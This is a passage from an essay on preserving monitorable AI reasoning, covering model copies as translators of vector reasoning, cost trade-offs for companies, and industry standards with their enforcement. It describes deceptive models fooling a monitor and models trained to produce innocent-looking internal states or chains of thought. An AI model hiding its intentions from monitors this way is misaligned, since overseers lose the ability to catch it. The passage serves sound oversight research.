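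A copy of the model might be the best reader of its reasoning, according to a theory by Anwar and colleagues. They divide a monitor's errors into misunderstanding the reasoning and misjudging whether the resulting behaviour is bad. A copy avoids the first kind of error because it interprets the reasoning just as the original does. But if the original is deceptive, its copy may be too, so people would still need another way to check the copy's translation of the reasoning.

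A good translator would also make it cheaper to abandon text. In the invented example in the previous section, a company with human researchers keeps text because switching would cost 1,300, including 500 for lost readability, and gain only 1,000. If a translator recovered four-fifths of the 500, the cost of switching would fall to 900, and the company would switch even without automating its research.

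That could be a reasonable decision if the translator worked as well as the company believed, but the company might overestimate it. Unlike written reasoning, a translation plays no part in the model's own calculation, so the model works equally well whether the translation is right or wrong. Training could also make the translations less reliable. If a company penalised a model whenever the translator found signs of bad intentions, the model might learn internal states that translated into something innocent, much as other models learned to write innocent chains of thought.

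### Competition between companies

*On keeping chains of thought monitorable* treats readable reasoning as a collective action problem. Every company might prefer that all of them keep it, but each could gain by being the one that doesn't. With Astra, several safety experts were less concerned about the model itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

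Existing promises and reporting duties probably wouldn't stop a company that expected an enormous gain from reasoning in vectors. They matter more when the gain is moderate, because a public filing, a weaker safety case or a harder release decision could then be enough to dissuade the company. Automation also matters most when the gain is moderate, but it makes a move to vectors more likely.

A standard would also need a way to catch companies that break it. Anyone with the right skills can inspect the architecture of open models, including those from Chinese companies that have not signed the European code. The AI Office can ask about closed models sold in Europe. Neither method reliably covers models that a company keeps for its own research. Faster progress would be worth the most there, and no customer would see the reasoning.
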